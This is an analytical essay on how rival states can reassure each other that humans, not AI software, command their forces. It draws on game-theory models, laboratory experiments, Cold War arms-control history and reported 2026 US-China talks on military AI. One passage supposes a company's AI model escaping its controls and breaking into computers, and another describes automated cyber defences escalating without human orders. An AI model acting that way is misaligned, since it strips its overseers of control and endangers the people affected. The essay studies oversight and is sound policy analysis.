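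| Size of first step (k), trust 0.2 | Security-seeking: hold back / automate | Exploiting: pretend / automate | Who leaves officers in command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.12 | Both kinds |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only security-seeking states |
| 0.8 | 0.08 / 0.16 | -0.08 / 0.32 | Neither |

If the step risks a loss of only 0.3, an exploiting state would take it too, to win the larger prize later, so B would learn little from A's restraint. If it risks 0.8, a frightened A would not dare to take it. If it risks 0.5, A loses 0.5 four times out of five, when B is exploiting, and gains 3 the fifth time. The attempt would usually fail, but it is still worth making because A gains 0.2 on average.

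With these payoffs, some suitable step exists however low trust is, but at low trust it is very hard to find. When t is 0.1, the range runs only from 0.2 to 0.25, and when t is 0.05, it runs from 0.1 to 0.11. A's planners would have to estimate the importance of the northern patrols relative to the whole command to within a few percentage points, which they could hardly do. If t is 1/2 or more, there is no upper limit, because a security-seeking state would hold back at any stakes.

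The range also depends on what an exploiting state hopes to win. Suppose its prize for automating alone is 7 instead of 2. When trust is 0.2, it would pretend at any step smaller than 0.7, while a security-seeking state would refuse any step larger than 0.67, so no step separates the two. When trust is 0.1, a prize of 3 is already too large for any step to separate them. These cases break Kydd's condition because the untrustworthy state is now more willing to take risks than the trustworthy one. If generals in an exploiting state believe that a fast headquarters wins wars outright, they may accept several years of human-run patrols for the chance to automate alone later.

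Even a well-chosen step works only if both states have some expectation that it means something. If A and B each expect the other to automate in both rounds, both will do so, and neither will learn anything. Yoder and Haynes, following Kydd, set this outcome aside because states that trust each other enough should be able to coordinate on a better one, but two headquarters that have never discussed the patrols may not be able to.

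### When nobody can see the step

In Kydd's model, each state sees the other's first move, but A can watch B's patrol boats all year without learning whether humans or AI command them. If B wanted to exploit A, it could secretly automate the patrols, take this year's gain and keep A's trust.

How much this matters depends on how often A would find out. Suppose A never raises a false alarm but misses some hidden delegations. After a year of finding nothing, and with the original payoffs, A should keep human control of its whole command only if the chance that B is security-seeking is at least as large as the chance that B is exploiting and A missed it.

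| Trust at the start | First steps that would work if A could see them | Share of hidden delegations A must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.67 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 to 1.50 | 57% |
| 0.4 | 0.80 to 4.00 | 33% |

Few intelligence services could promise to find three quarters of the command systems a rival had hidden. The table also understates the difficulty, because the steps in the middle column would shift once B expected A to miss some cheating.

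In practice A would have only partial evidence. Suppose A's trust in B is 0.3. When A's boats do something unexpected, B's boats sometimes pause for a few minutes, as they would if they had to ask an officer. They pause 90 per cent of the time if officers are in command and 60 per cent of the time if software is, because B might have programmed the software to wait. Assume for simplicity that only a security-seeking B would leave its officers in command. The odds that B is security-seeking start at 3 to 7, and each pause multiplies them by 90/60, or 1.5.

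| What A has seen | Trust in B |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| One pause | 0.39 |
| Two pauses | 0.49 |
| Three pauses | 0.59 |
| Three pauses, then an encounter without one | 0.27 |

After three pauses, A's trust has passed the threshold of 1/2. But an encounter without a pause is four times as likely if software is in control than if officers are, so a single one cancels the gain from all three. Even if B is honest, its officers fail to pause one time in ten, so there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one such encounter in ten.

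The three pauses also have to be independent. If the same line of code produces all three, A has seen one sign three times, and its trust should stay at 0.39. If B's software also pauses 90 per cent of the time, A's trust stays at 0.30 however many encounters it watches.

A security-seeking B may also have automated out of fear, which makes every sign weaker. If a security-seeking B leaves officers in command only 57 per cent of the time, three pauses raise A's trust only to 0.48, just short of the threshold. That rate is about how often the benign players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment cooperated when it was in their interest.

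A should therefore look for behaviour that is much rarer when software commands than when officers do, even if it is rare in both cases. Suppose B's boats lose a good position in a real confrontation because they were waiting for permission. If this happens in 30 per cent of confrontations when officers command and in 3 per cent when software does, seeing it once raises A's confidence that officers are in command from 0.30 to 0.81. A B that wanted to exploit A could easily pause in a harmless encounter, but it would rarely give up a real advantage just to appear slow. However, A's admirals would also learn that B's forces are slow, so even a B that only wants security has reason to hide the best proof it could offer.

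### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round game with both moves visible, so their results show how well reassurance works without hidden delegation. In the main round, payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and -1 were worth $1, $0.67, $0.33 and $0. The opening round used the same dollar amounts multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2.

After the first round, each player saw what the partner had done, guessed whether the partner was benign, and said how sure they were. A correct guess earned $0.50. The players took part in 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games, and the computer paired them at random each time, so nobody could build a reputation.

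The results broadly matched Kydd's prediction. Benign pairs cooperated most in the main round after a medium-sized opening round. Hostile players' cooperation in the opening round fell steeply as the multiplier rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while benign players' cooperation stayed roughly level up to 0.6 and then dropped. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative opening moves when the multiplier was 0.2, but nearly 85 per cent when it was 2. Players' trust rose more after a cooperative move that had put more money at risk.

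But cooperation fell far short of what the model predicted, although Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured it. According to the model, pairs of benign players, who both wanted to cooperate, should always have done so in the main round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust combined, their best rate was just over 40 per cent, after an opening round worth 0.6 times as much as the main one. Under the most favourable conditions, with a two-in-three chance of a benign partner, the rate peaked at 54 per cent.

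Low initial trust made conflict more likely. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, benign pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even after medium-sized opening rounds. Kydd had written that cooperation was possible however mistrustful the players were at first. Yoder and Haynes reject this as a description of how people behave, but they point out that a narrower range of steps works in his model when trust is low, so the result does not refute its logic. No player started with trust below one in three, and a real rival might well start with less.

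Some players also seemed unwilling to learn. Yoder and Haynes looked at benign players in situations where it made sense to cooperate in the opening round. When their partner cooperated, those who had refused to cooperate raised their trust by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had cooperated. The refusers also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time against 79 per cent. Yoder and Haynes accept that caution about money may explain some of the refusals, but it does not explain the worse guesses. They conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people, and that its presence gives everyone else less reason to cooperate.

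The players were students, but this is less of an objection than it may appear. Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the general public, and found that scholars exaggerate the differences between the two groups. The laboratory setting may matter more because, unlike states, the players could not talk, had no shared history and did not answer to a parliament. These differences could make reassurance between states either easier or harder.

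Experiments by the political scientist Kai Quek, summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai QUEK* page, point to a similar failure on the receiving side. In three controlled experiments about threats, players with more resolve were more likely to sacrifice money to signal it, but the players who saw the signal did not give way as the senders expected. If the same is true of peaceful gestures, A may feel it has made a real sacrifice while B barely notices.

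Quek later tested four kinds of costly signal and found that one, which he calls "reducible costs", can be convincing even when the costs are low. A sender pays such a cost at the start and can recover it by keeping its word. A might, for example, train several hundred more staff officers so that every command post has a rested crew at night. If A meant to let software decide, it would waste most of that money. B could count the graduates of A's staff college, but it could not tell whether they simply approved whatever the machine proposed.

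### Whether words can help

Talk between governments may help even where costly gestures work only partly. Economists call statements that are free to make "cheap talk". Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 paper on arms races showed how fear can spread from a few eager governments to all the others. It also showed that if few enough governments want to build weapons whatever their rivals do, there is an equilibrium in which cheap talk beforehand makes an arms race very unlikely.

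An example with invented numbers shows how that is possible. Out of every 100 governments, 5 are exploiting, 10 are nervous and 85 are relaxed. Giving up human control lowers a government's payoff by 0.2 if it is exploiting, 5 if it is nervous and 10 if it is relaxed. Being the only restrained side lowers the payoff by 100, automating against a restrained rival raises it by 0.5, and mutual restraint leaves it unchanged.

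Without communication, a nervous government has an expected loss of 5 if it does not automate (a 5 per cent chance of losing 100) and about 4.5 if it does, so it automates. A relaxed government now faces a 15 per cent chance of losing 100 if it does not automate, so it automates too, with an expected loss of a little under 10.

Each government now says beforehand whether it is "calm" or "alarmed". If both say they are calm, the relaxed ones hold back. If both say they are alarmed, both hold back. If they say different things, both automate. An exploiting government will say it is calm, because it wants its rival to hold back. A nervous government does best to admit that it is alarmed, which gives it an average loss of 4.5, compared with 4.58 if it said it was calm and automated anyway. Two governments that say they are alarmed can trust each other because an exploiting one would never have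 said so.

The relaxed governments benefit most. A relaxed government that hears "calm" knows that its rival is either relaxed or exploiting, with a chance of under 6 per cent that it is exploiting. The government's expected loss from holding back is therefore under 6, well below the 10 it would lose by automating. Both sides keep human control in 73 per cent of meetings, compared with none before.

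The arrangement is fragile. If the bonus for automating against a restrained rival rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a nervous government does slightly better by claiming to be calm and automating secretly. A relaxed government then learns nothing from a rival's claim to be calm, and all governments automate again.

In Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay's 2013 formal model, which supports the pessimists, talking does not keep cooperation from breaking down. The hopeful result differs because some governments gain by admitting their fear. If every government does best by sounding peaceful, whatever it intends to do, they all say the same thing and nobody learns from it. The hopeful result requires some governments that gain less from deceiving a rival than from finding another government as frightened as they are.

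Whether talk can reassure a rival depends on how much a secretly automated headquarters would gain against one run by officers. If commanders on both sides think it would win the war, talk is useless. If they think it would gain a few hours over a rival whose forces can survive a slow start, talk may help. State A would tell state B more by admitting that A's generals believe B has automated and are asking to do the same than by repeating a pledge of human control. If A planned to exploit B's restraint, it would have little reason to admit this, because the admission would put B on its guard.

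Public promises can be more reassuring than private ones because leaders can suffer politically for breaking them. Quek has studied the political losses of leaders who enter a conflict after promising not to fight, and he sees the risk of such losses as a way to reassure a rival. This works less well for a promise to keep people in command, because voters cannot punish a breach they never discover. Laws and institutions that constrain a government could make discovery more likely.

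### Taking the other side's view

Reassurance also depends on whether people in B can imagine that A is afraid. Scholars sometimes call this security dilemma sensibility. A definition quoted in the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China* includes understanding "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking that fear". It seems natural to ask officials to put themselves in the rival's place. Yoder and Haynes's players could not have done this with any real country, but other researchers have tried it with Chinese and American citizens.

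*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports parallel survey experiments in the United States and China. People in both countries tended to think in ways that feed the security dilemma, and the tendency was especially strong among Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other country's perspective changed the policies they supported, but often moved them towards escalation.

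They explain that trying to see an adversary's perspective can backfire when people see a threat to their own identity or goals. Summarizing the study in *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) adds that the effect depended on what respondents already believed about the adversary. Suppose two analysts in A try to see the strait through B's eyes. The first already thinks B is frightened, so she pictures B's officers watching A's missiles and recommends moving some of them back. The second already thinks B wants the strait, so he pictures B's leaders planning to take it and recommends more missiles. Both have made an honest effort, and the second may be right. If B does want the strait, understanding B ought to make A more wary.

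Landau-Wells's experiment suggests that people are bad at guessing why others feel threatened. She asked some of her 839 American participants to rate climate change or illegal immigration on nine kinds of possible harm, and asked others to guess the answers of people who were worried about the issue. Guessers who considered the issue dangerous themselves beat chance, but those who did not hit the plausible range of answers less often than random guessing would have. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first made no significant difference.

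In Landau-Wells's study, Americans judged other Americans, without secrecy or rivalry, so judging a foreign military is likely to be harder. A's officials know that A has no plan to attack, so A does not seem dangerous to them. If the study's result carries over, they are the people least able to work out what B fears about A's command system.

Facts alone may not change many minds either. Quek and Mark Bell surveyed people in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted some respondents to think about four things that ought to ease the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side fears the other. None of these seemed to lower perceptions of threat easily. A single survey prompt is much weaker than years of diplomacy, but roughly comparable to one speech or press release.

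*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph that reviews research of this kind, calls the problem a "perspective paradox" because bias is strongest in dangerous rivalries, where accurate understanding matters most. Abbe recommends that officials look for information about the rival's view instead of imagining it, and test their assumptions against what they find. She also recommends more language training and study abroad for American personnel, and slower decisions where possible, because tired and hurried people rely on first impressions.

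To reassure B, A needs to find out what B's officers say about A's command system. Their military journals, exercise scenarios and questions at meetings may reveal which purchases frightened them. A may learn that B ignored A's declaration of human control but focused on a contract for faster data links. A could then explain the links, delay them, or connect them only to its air defences.

### Convincing a committee

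Leaders usually hear about a rival's gesture from advisers who have already argued about its meaning. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues, reports a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm. Groups initially rated the adversary as more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their estimates less when new information arrived. First impressions may therefore matter more in a small group than any later signal, even a costly one.

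The experiment did not cover whether the adversary was peaceful, which is a separate question from its resolve. If groups are equally slow to revise their trust, though, they need far more evidence. In the patrol boat example, three pauses raised trust from 0.30 to 0.59. A committee that gave each pause half the weight it deserved would need six. Encounters that reveal anything might happen only a few times a year.

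Discussion also does not seem to remove the biases that make people suspicious, such as treating an adversary's offer as worse because the adversary made it. In three other group experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and more diverse groups did no better. In 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, aggressive choices became more likely as hawkish advisers came to dominate, even after allowing for the president's own views. A gesture that would persuade B's foreign minister may therefore achieve nothing if B's air force chief speaks first.

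A can ease some of B's suspicion by explaining a new command system before B's analysts have agreed on what it is, because analysts who have settled on an alarming interpretation will probably keep it. An announcement made a month after the first satellite photographs comes too late to shape that first impression.

A's own committee has to interpret whatever B does in return. A can ask each adviser to write down a probability that B is security-seeking before the meeting, and again after each new piece of evidence. If the individual estimates rise from 0.30 to 0.40 but the committee's agreed estimate stays at 0.30, the leader will know that the discussion, not the evidence, kept it there.

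## Agreements and crisis channels

In the autumn of 1991, Washington and Moscow began reassuring each other by cutting their nuclear weapons. Over about four months, George H. W. Bush, Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin answered one another's cuts without a treaty or inspectors. Six years earlier, Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused. An adviser who wants a rival to match restraint on AI in military command can learn from both cases.

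### Cuts without inspection, 1991 to 1992

The cuts, now known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, mainly concerned tactical weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for use on or near a battlefield.

| Date | Leader | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 1991 | Bush | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles; remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and naval air bases; take bombers off alert |
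| 5 October 1991 | Gorbachev | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines; remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and multipurpose submarines; take bombers off alert; stop nuclear tests for a year |
| 29 January 1992 | Yeltsin | Keep Gorbachev's promises, and destroy a third of the sea-based tactical warheads and half of those for air defence and aircraft |

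Bush chose announcements over a treaty because he was short of time. The talks that produced the START treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years, and in August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow had raised doubts about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Thousands of the smallest weapons were spread across republics that were about to become independent. Inspectors could not have counted them quickly, since some were artillery shells, which are easy to hide.

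Gorbachev agreed because he wanted those warheads back under central control as much as Bush did, and because cuts on both sides made the order easier to give to his generals. The American army and navy were also giving up weapons they had little use for. After German reunification, short-range missiles in Europe could hit little except the territory of friendly countries, and nuclear weapons on ships caused disputes whenever the ships visited foreign ports. The United States kept its nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe and thousands of long-range warheads, so Soviet cheating would not have left it defenceless.

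The United States finished its withdrawals by July 1992, and Russia reported that it had brought the last tactical warheads home from the other republics that May. Nobody outside Russia could confirm how many it destroyed. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 had ranged from 12,000 to almost 22,000 warheads, so there was no agreed starting figure. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. Moscow replied that the initiatives had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. In 2023 Russia announced that it was stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, three decades after withdrawing them from there.

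These doubts reduce the value of the initiatives but do not eliminate it. Even if Russia kept many warheads it had promised to destroy, the two armies removed thousands of weapons from front-line units while the Soviet state was collapsing. But the promises gave neither government a way to resolve later suspicions, which grew as relations worsened.

### A moratorium that Washington would not match

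Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and would not resume as long as the United States also refrained. He extended the pause several times. The United States carried out about 20 tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and could easily pause, whereas American laboratories were still testing warheads for new missiles. Some tests also served Reagan's missile defence programme. American officials argued that a country relying on nuclear weapons had to test them, and they suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the size limit in an earlier treaty. They also remembered the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which Moscow ended with a large series of tests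 that it had clearly prepared in advance.

Verification was one of the administration's objections, but it was a weaker one than it would have been for artillery shells, because seismometers can detect all but the smallest underground explosions from far away. In the summer of 1986 Soviet scientists let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The House of Representatives voted that August to cut off money for most American tests, then dropped the measure in October to avoid constraining Reagan at the Reykjavik summit.

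Washington refused to match the Soviet halt to nuclear tests, which it could check fairly well, but five years later it invited Moscow to join in arms cuts that it could hardly check at all. Verification cannot explain the difference. Stopping tests would have forced the Reagan administration to give up programmes it wanted, while Bush's cuts mostly removed weapons that had become a burden. The United States lost very little in 1991 by being the only side without nuclear artillery, so its trust threshold was low. Relations had also improved greatly by then, and both governments feared that a warhead would fall into the wrong hands.

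What each leader asked for also mattered. In 1985 Gorbachev asked the United States to match his moratorium on nuclear testing, which happened to suit his own timetable. He renewed the request on 5 October 1991, when he announced a one-year moratorium. Congress imposed an American moratorium within a year, after the Soviet Union had broken up and the case for new warheads had weakened.

For states A and B across their strait, this suggests that A should first offer to give up something that A considers dangerous and that B would also be glad to lose, such as software that can launch missiles at B on a false alarm. If A instead asks B to give up software that plans its supply convoys, B will probably treat the request as an attempt to slow its army down.

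### Osgood's graduated steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a general method he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side begins with a small conciliatory step, which it announces beforehand as part of a deliberate policy. It invites the rival to reply in whatever form it chooses, and carries out the step on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. It keeps taking such steps for a considerable time even without a reply, and makes them as easy to check as possible. It takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates, and always keeps its ability to retaliate and to resist a conventional attack.

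The usual example of easing tensions through announced concessions is from 1963. On 10 June John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Nikita Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union was ending production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline ten days after the speech, and in August they signed a treaty, with Britain, banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode, noted that the early concessions gave up little, and the bombers were probably going to be phased out anyway. The Cuban missile crisis eight months before had also frightened both leaders, so the concessions alone do not explain the agreements. Psychologists including Svenn Lindskold later tested parts of the method in laboratory games and found that players who announced a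 conciliatory move and then kept their word generally got more cooperation.

Gorbachev's moratorium followed several of Osgood's rules. He announced it, kept to it and persisted for a long time without a reply. But it was one large step that only an identical step could answer. Osgood's method depends on varied steps, because a rival that cannot reciprocate in one way may be able to do so in another.

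Steps on human control in command should begin with those that A loses least by taking and end with those that B can observe best. In the possible sequence below, A has already hardened its forces, so that no step leaves it open to a disabling strike.

| Step | What A announces | What B can observe | When A should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which decisions only officers may make, and which functions already run automatically | The published rules, and A's written answers to B's questions | No need, since A gives up nothing |
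| 2 | One exercise in three will run with the command software switched off | The exercise, from inside one command post | B uses its visits to map A's radio links |
| 3 | A will disconnect planning software from its missile batteries in the north | The disconnected equipment, on a visit | B's forces press harder in the north than elsewhere |
| 4 | A will move those batteries inland, out of range of B | The move, by satellite | B moves its own launchers forward |

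Under the first three steps, A could still secretly delegate decisions to AI, for instance through a second data link. The fourth step works whether a human or an AI gives A's orders. Launchers that need several hours to drive back within range cannot take part in a surprise attack, so B's officers have those hours to make their own decisions. Kydd's model implies that a step must also be risky enough to deter a state that intends to exploit its rival, and the fourth step best meets that condition.

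A has to decide in advance how long it will wait for B to reply. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is building up out of fear. In any half-year, B has a 40 per cent chance of replying if it is afraid, and a 10 per cent chance of doing something that looks like a reply if it has other motives.

| Half-years without a reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened rivals that would still not have replied (%) | 60 | 36 | 22 | 13 |
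| Probability that B is acting out of fear (%) | 31 | 23 | 16 | 12 |

If A gave up after six months, it would abandon three out of five frightened rivals, compared with about one in eight after two years. With these invented numbers, waiting two years is sensible, so A should choose steps it can tolerate for that long without a reply. If B does reply in the first six months, the chance that it is acting out of fear rises to 73 per cent, and A can move on to the next step.

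If B does nothing, A should stop adding steps. If B moves launchers forward into the space A has left, A should bring its own batteries back at once and state publicly why. A can do either without handing its decisions to software.

### What the experts proposed in September 2026

A and B can do some of this jointly through agreements. A measure can help with hidden delegation only by letting the rival see more, reducing the harm from misjudging the rival, or giving people more time to decide.

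In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which contains an American proposal by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese one by Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University. Both are part of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines that stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and health care. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for incidents involving AI.

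The red lines could make misjudging a rival less dangerous. If A were confident that B's software would not cut A's links to its missiles in the first minute, A's officers could take longer to decide. But both versions restrict only what a machine may start by itself, so a human general in B could still order the same attack. The victim would see the intrusion but could not tell whether a person or a machine had started it. Compliance would be easier to judge under a ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command, whoever orders them, because a victim that could trace the intrusion to B would know that B had broken the rule. Armed forces would resist such a ban, especially where the same network also carries conventional orders.

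A shared definition of human control would reveal nothing by itself, but it would tell inspectors and analysts what to look for. If it included a number, it could also give officers more time to decide. For example, A can use an exercise to test the rule "An officer must have at least ten minutes and one source of information that does not come from the AI." Governments will find it much easier to sign a definition that only requires "meaningful" control. The Brookings and Tsinghua group took a more modest approach, producing parallel glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* says the aim was for each side to understand precisely what the other means. Two honest definitions that differ may be more useful than a single vague one, because each side then knows which of the other's promises to discount.

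Jiang's hotline addresses accidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A call could establish that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But an attacker would also claim to have had an accident, so the caller can make the claim more believable by sharing information that an attacker would rarely give. If the caller reveals which network addresses its runaway program is using and how to block it, the other country can stop the program whether or not it believes the caller.

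Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them. The two countries are also organised differently for such talks. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the department that deals with nuclear weapons and arms control, while in Washington the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies each handle part of the subject.

### What the governments agreed

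Official talks between the US and China on AI began mainly from concerns about cyber risk and misuse, rather than AI in military command. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). American officials had wanted to explore a new channel after the AI company Anthropic warned of the cyber risk from its Mythos model. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) adds that both governments feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

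American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under Biden, but no second round followed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that a new series of talks began around the Washington summit of September 2026, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

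*Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report published by Mint, describes the US-Chinese dialogue as a way for each side to notify the other of AI-related threats. It was set up by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, neither of whom commands any forces. One government could use the channel to warn the other that a company's model had escaped its controls and was breaking into computers, which might prevent the other from mistaking the break-in for an attack. The channel would help less if a missile battery had moved on a machine's order, unless it also connected military officers.

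Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He also said no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

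If both governments meant this, it would go beyond the November 2024 statement on nuclear use, because it would cover conventional war, where the earlier pledges are weakest. The evidence that both meant it is thin. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", in a sentence that does not mention the military. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints that phrase beside Bessent's. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

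A three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin on the same day produced a little more on nuclear weapons. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. The White House statement promised dialogues on minimising nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to start expert dialogues, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment, but Hilotin's *No winners in nuclear war* (2026) reports that the declaration set no deadline or format for the talks.

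| Measure | Can the rival see more? | Does misjudging the rival cost less? | Do people get more time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines on AI and nuclear command (proposed) | No | Yes, if both sides keep to them | Yes, if officers trust them |
| Shared definition of human control (proposed) | Not by itself, though each side learns what to look for | No | Only if it sets a minimum |
| Military hotline for AI incidents (proposed) | A little, from what the caller reveals | Yes, after accidents | Yes, if someone answers |
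| Incident channel and dialogue (agreed in September) | A little | Yes, for incidents outside command | Unclear |
| Shenzhen understanding (reported in November) | No | No | Not until it has agreed limits |
| Three-power crisis mechanism (proposed by Xi) | No | Possibly | Yes, if someone answers |

None of the measures in the table gives a rival much evidence of who makes the decisions in a headquarters. Their benefits are mostly in the other two columns, and a state can gain them without knowing whether its rival has delegated decisions to AI.

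### How the measures fail

Hotlines often fail because nobody answers. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon that the United States had tracked across its territory and shot down. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Duty officers also get no practice on a line used only for emergencies. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 avoid this by exchanging routine notices, such as those of planned missile launches, so duty officers on both sides know that the equipment works and that someone is there.

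Governments also close channels to punish each other. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until November 2023. The new channel depends on a relationship under many other strains. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the détente.

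A hotline may be too slow even when someone answers it. Suppose two automated cyber defences react to each other every five seconds. If duty officers need ten minutes to connect, identify themselves and find an interpreter, the machines will have made 120 moves before the officers start talking. The hotline therefore needs to be backed by a rule that works before anyone talks. A and B could each program their defences to block intrusions inside their own networks but never to strike back outside them unless a person orders it. A can adopt that rule alone, though it would lose some speed, and the exchange then stops growing while the officers talk.

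At the Beijing summit in May, the United States and China agreed on "strategic stability", but they define it differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. American arms-control specialists normally mean that neither side would gain by striking first with nuclear weapons, while Xi has applied the phrase to the relationship as a whole. Jiang wants a shared definition of human control to avoid the same problem, since two countries could use identical language to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

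Bessent's wording leaves plenty of room for that. The next table compares it with human control in the full sense.

| Case | Is a human involved? | Do people control the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves 40 proposed attacks an hour | Yes | Probably not |
| Ships sail unless an officer objects within a minute | Arguably | Probably not |
| A general starts a campaign and software picks every target | Yes, at the start | Not over the targets |
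| Software sinks one patrol boat by itself | No, but the action may not count as "major" | No |
| An officer studies the machine's advice for ten minutes and can refuse it | Yes | Yes |

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a conflict. A and B could begin with a list like this one. Each government would mark the cases it considers permissible, and they would exchange answers. Neither would have to open a command post or agree on a definition, and each difference in their answers would identify conduct that one government thinks their shared promise allows and the other does not.

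### What to watch for

The next chance for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet. An adviser should look first for a sentence that mentions military decisions and appears in both countries' accounts, in Chinese and in English. That would be a real advance, because the Shenzhen understanding exists only in an American official's interview, whereas in November 2024 both governments published the same sentence about nuclear use. In its account of Shenzhen, Beijing also promised an action plan for the relationship and greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so the adviser can check whether the plan has a separate line on military AI.

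A also needs to know who answers the incident channel. A channel staffed day and night by officers who can reach a commander is far more useful than one between two finance officials' offices. A should make test calls and record how long each answer takes. If the average rises from four minutes to forty over a year, the channel is deteriorating, even if both governments still praise it. A refusal to take a test call during a trade dispute is a stronger warning, because a military crisis would strain relations far more.

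If B doesn't answer a call, its duty officer may lack permission to speak, as Freeman describes, so silence is weak evidence that B has automated its command or is about to attack. A should decide before any crisis what it will do if nobody answers. It should choose a response that a frightened B would not mistake for an attack, such as keeping its own launchers where they are and repeating the message in public.

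A's own end of the line needs the same scrutiny. If one of A's systems fires by mistake at night, the duty officer has to be able to tell B that it was A's error without waiting for a minister's approval. Few governments give duty officers that authority, since admitting fault is embarrassing and may have legal consequences. If A does not, it should expect its own line to be as slow as B's.
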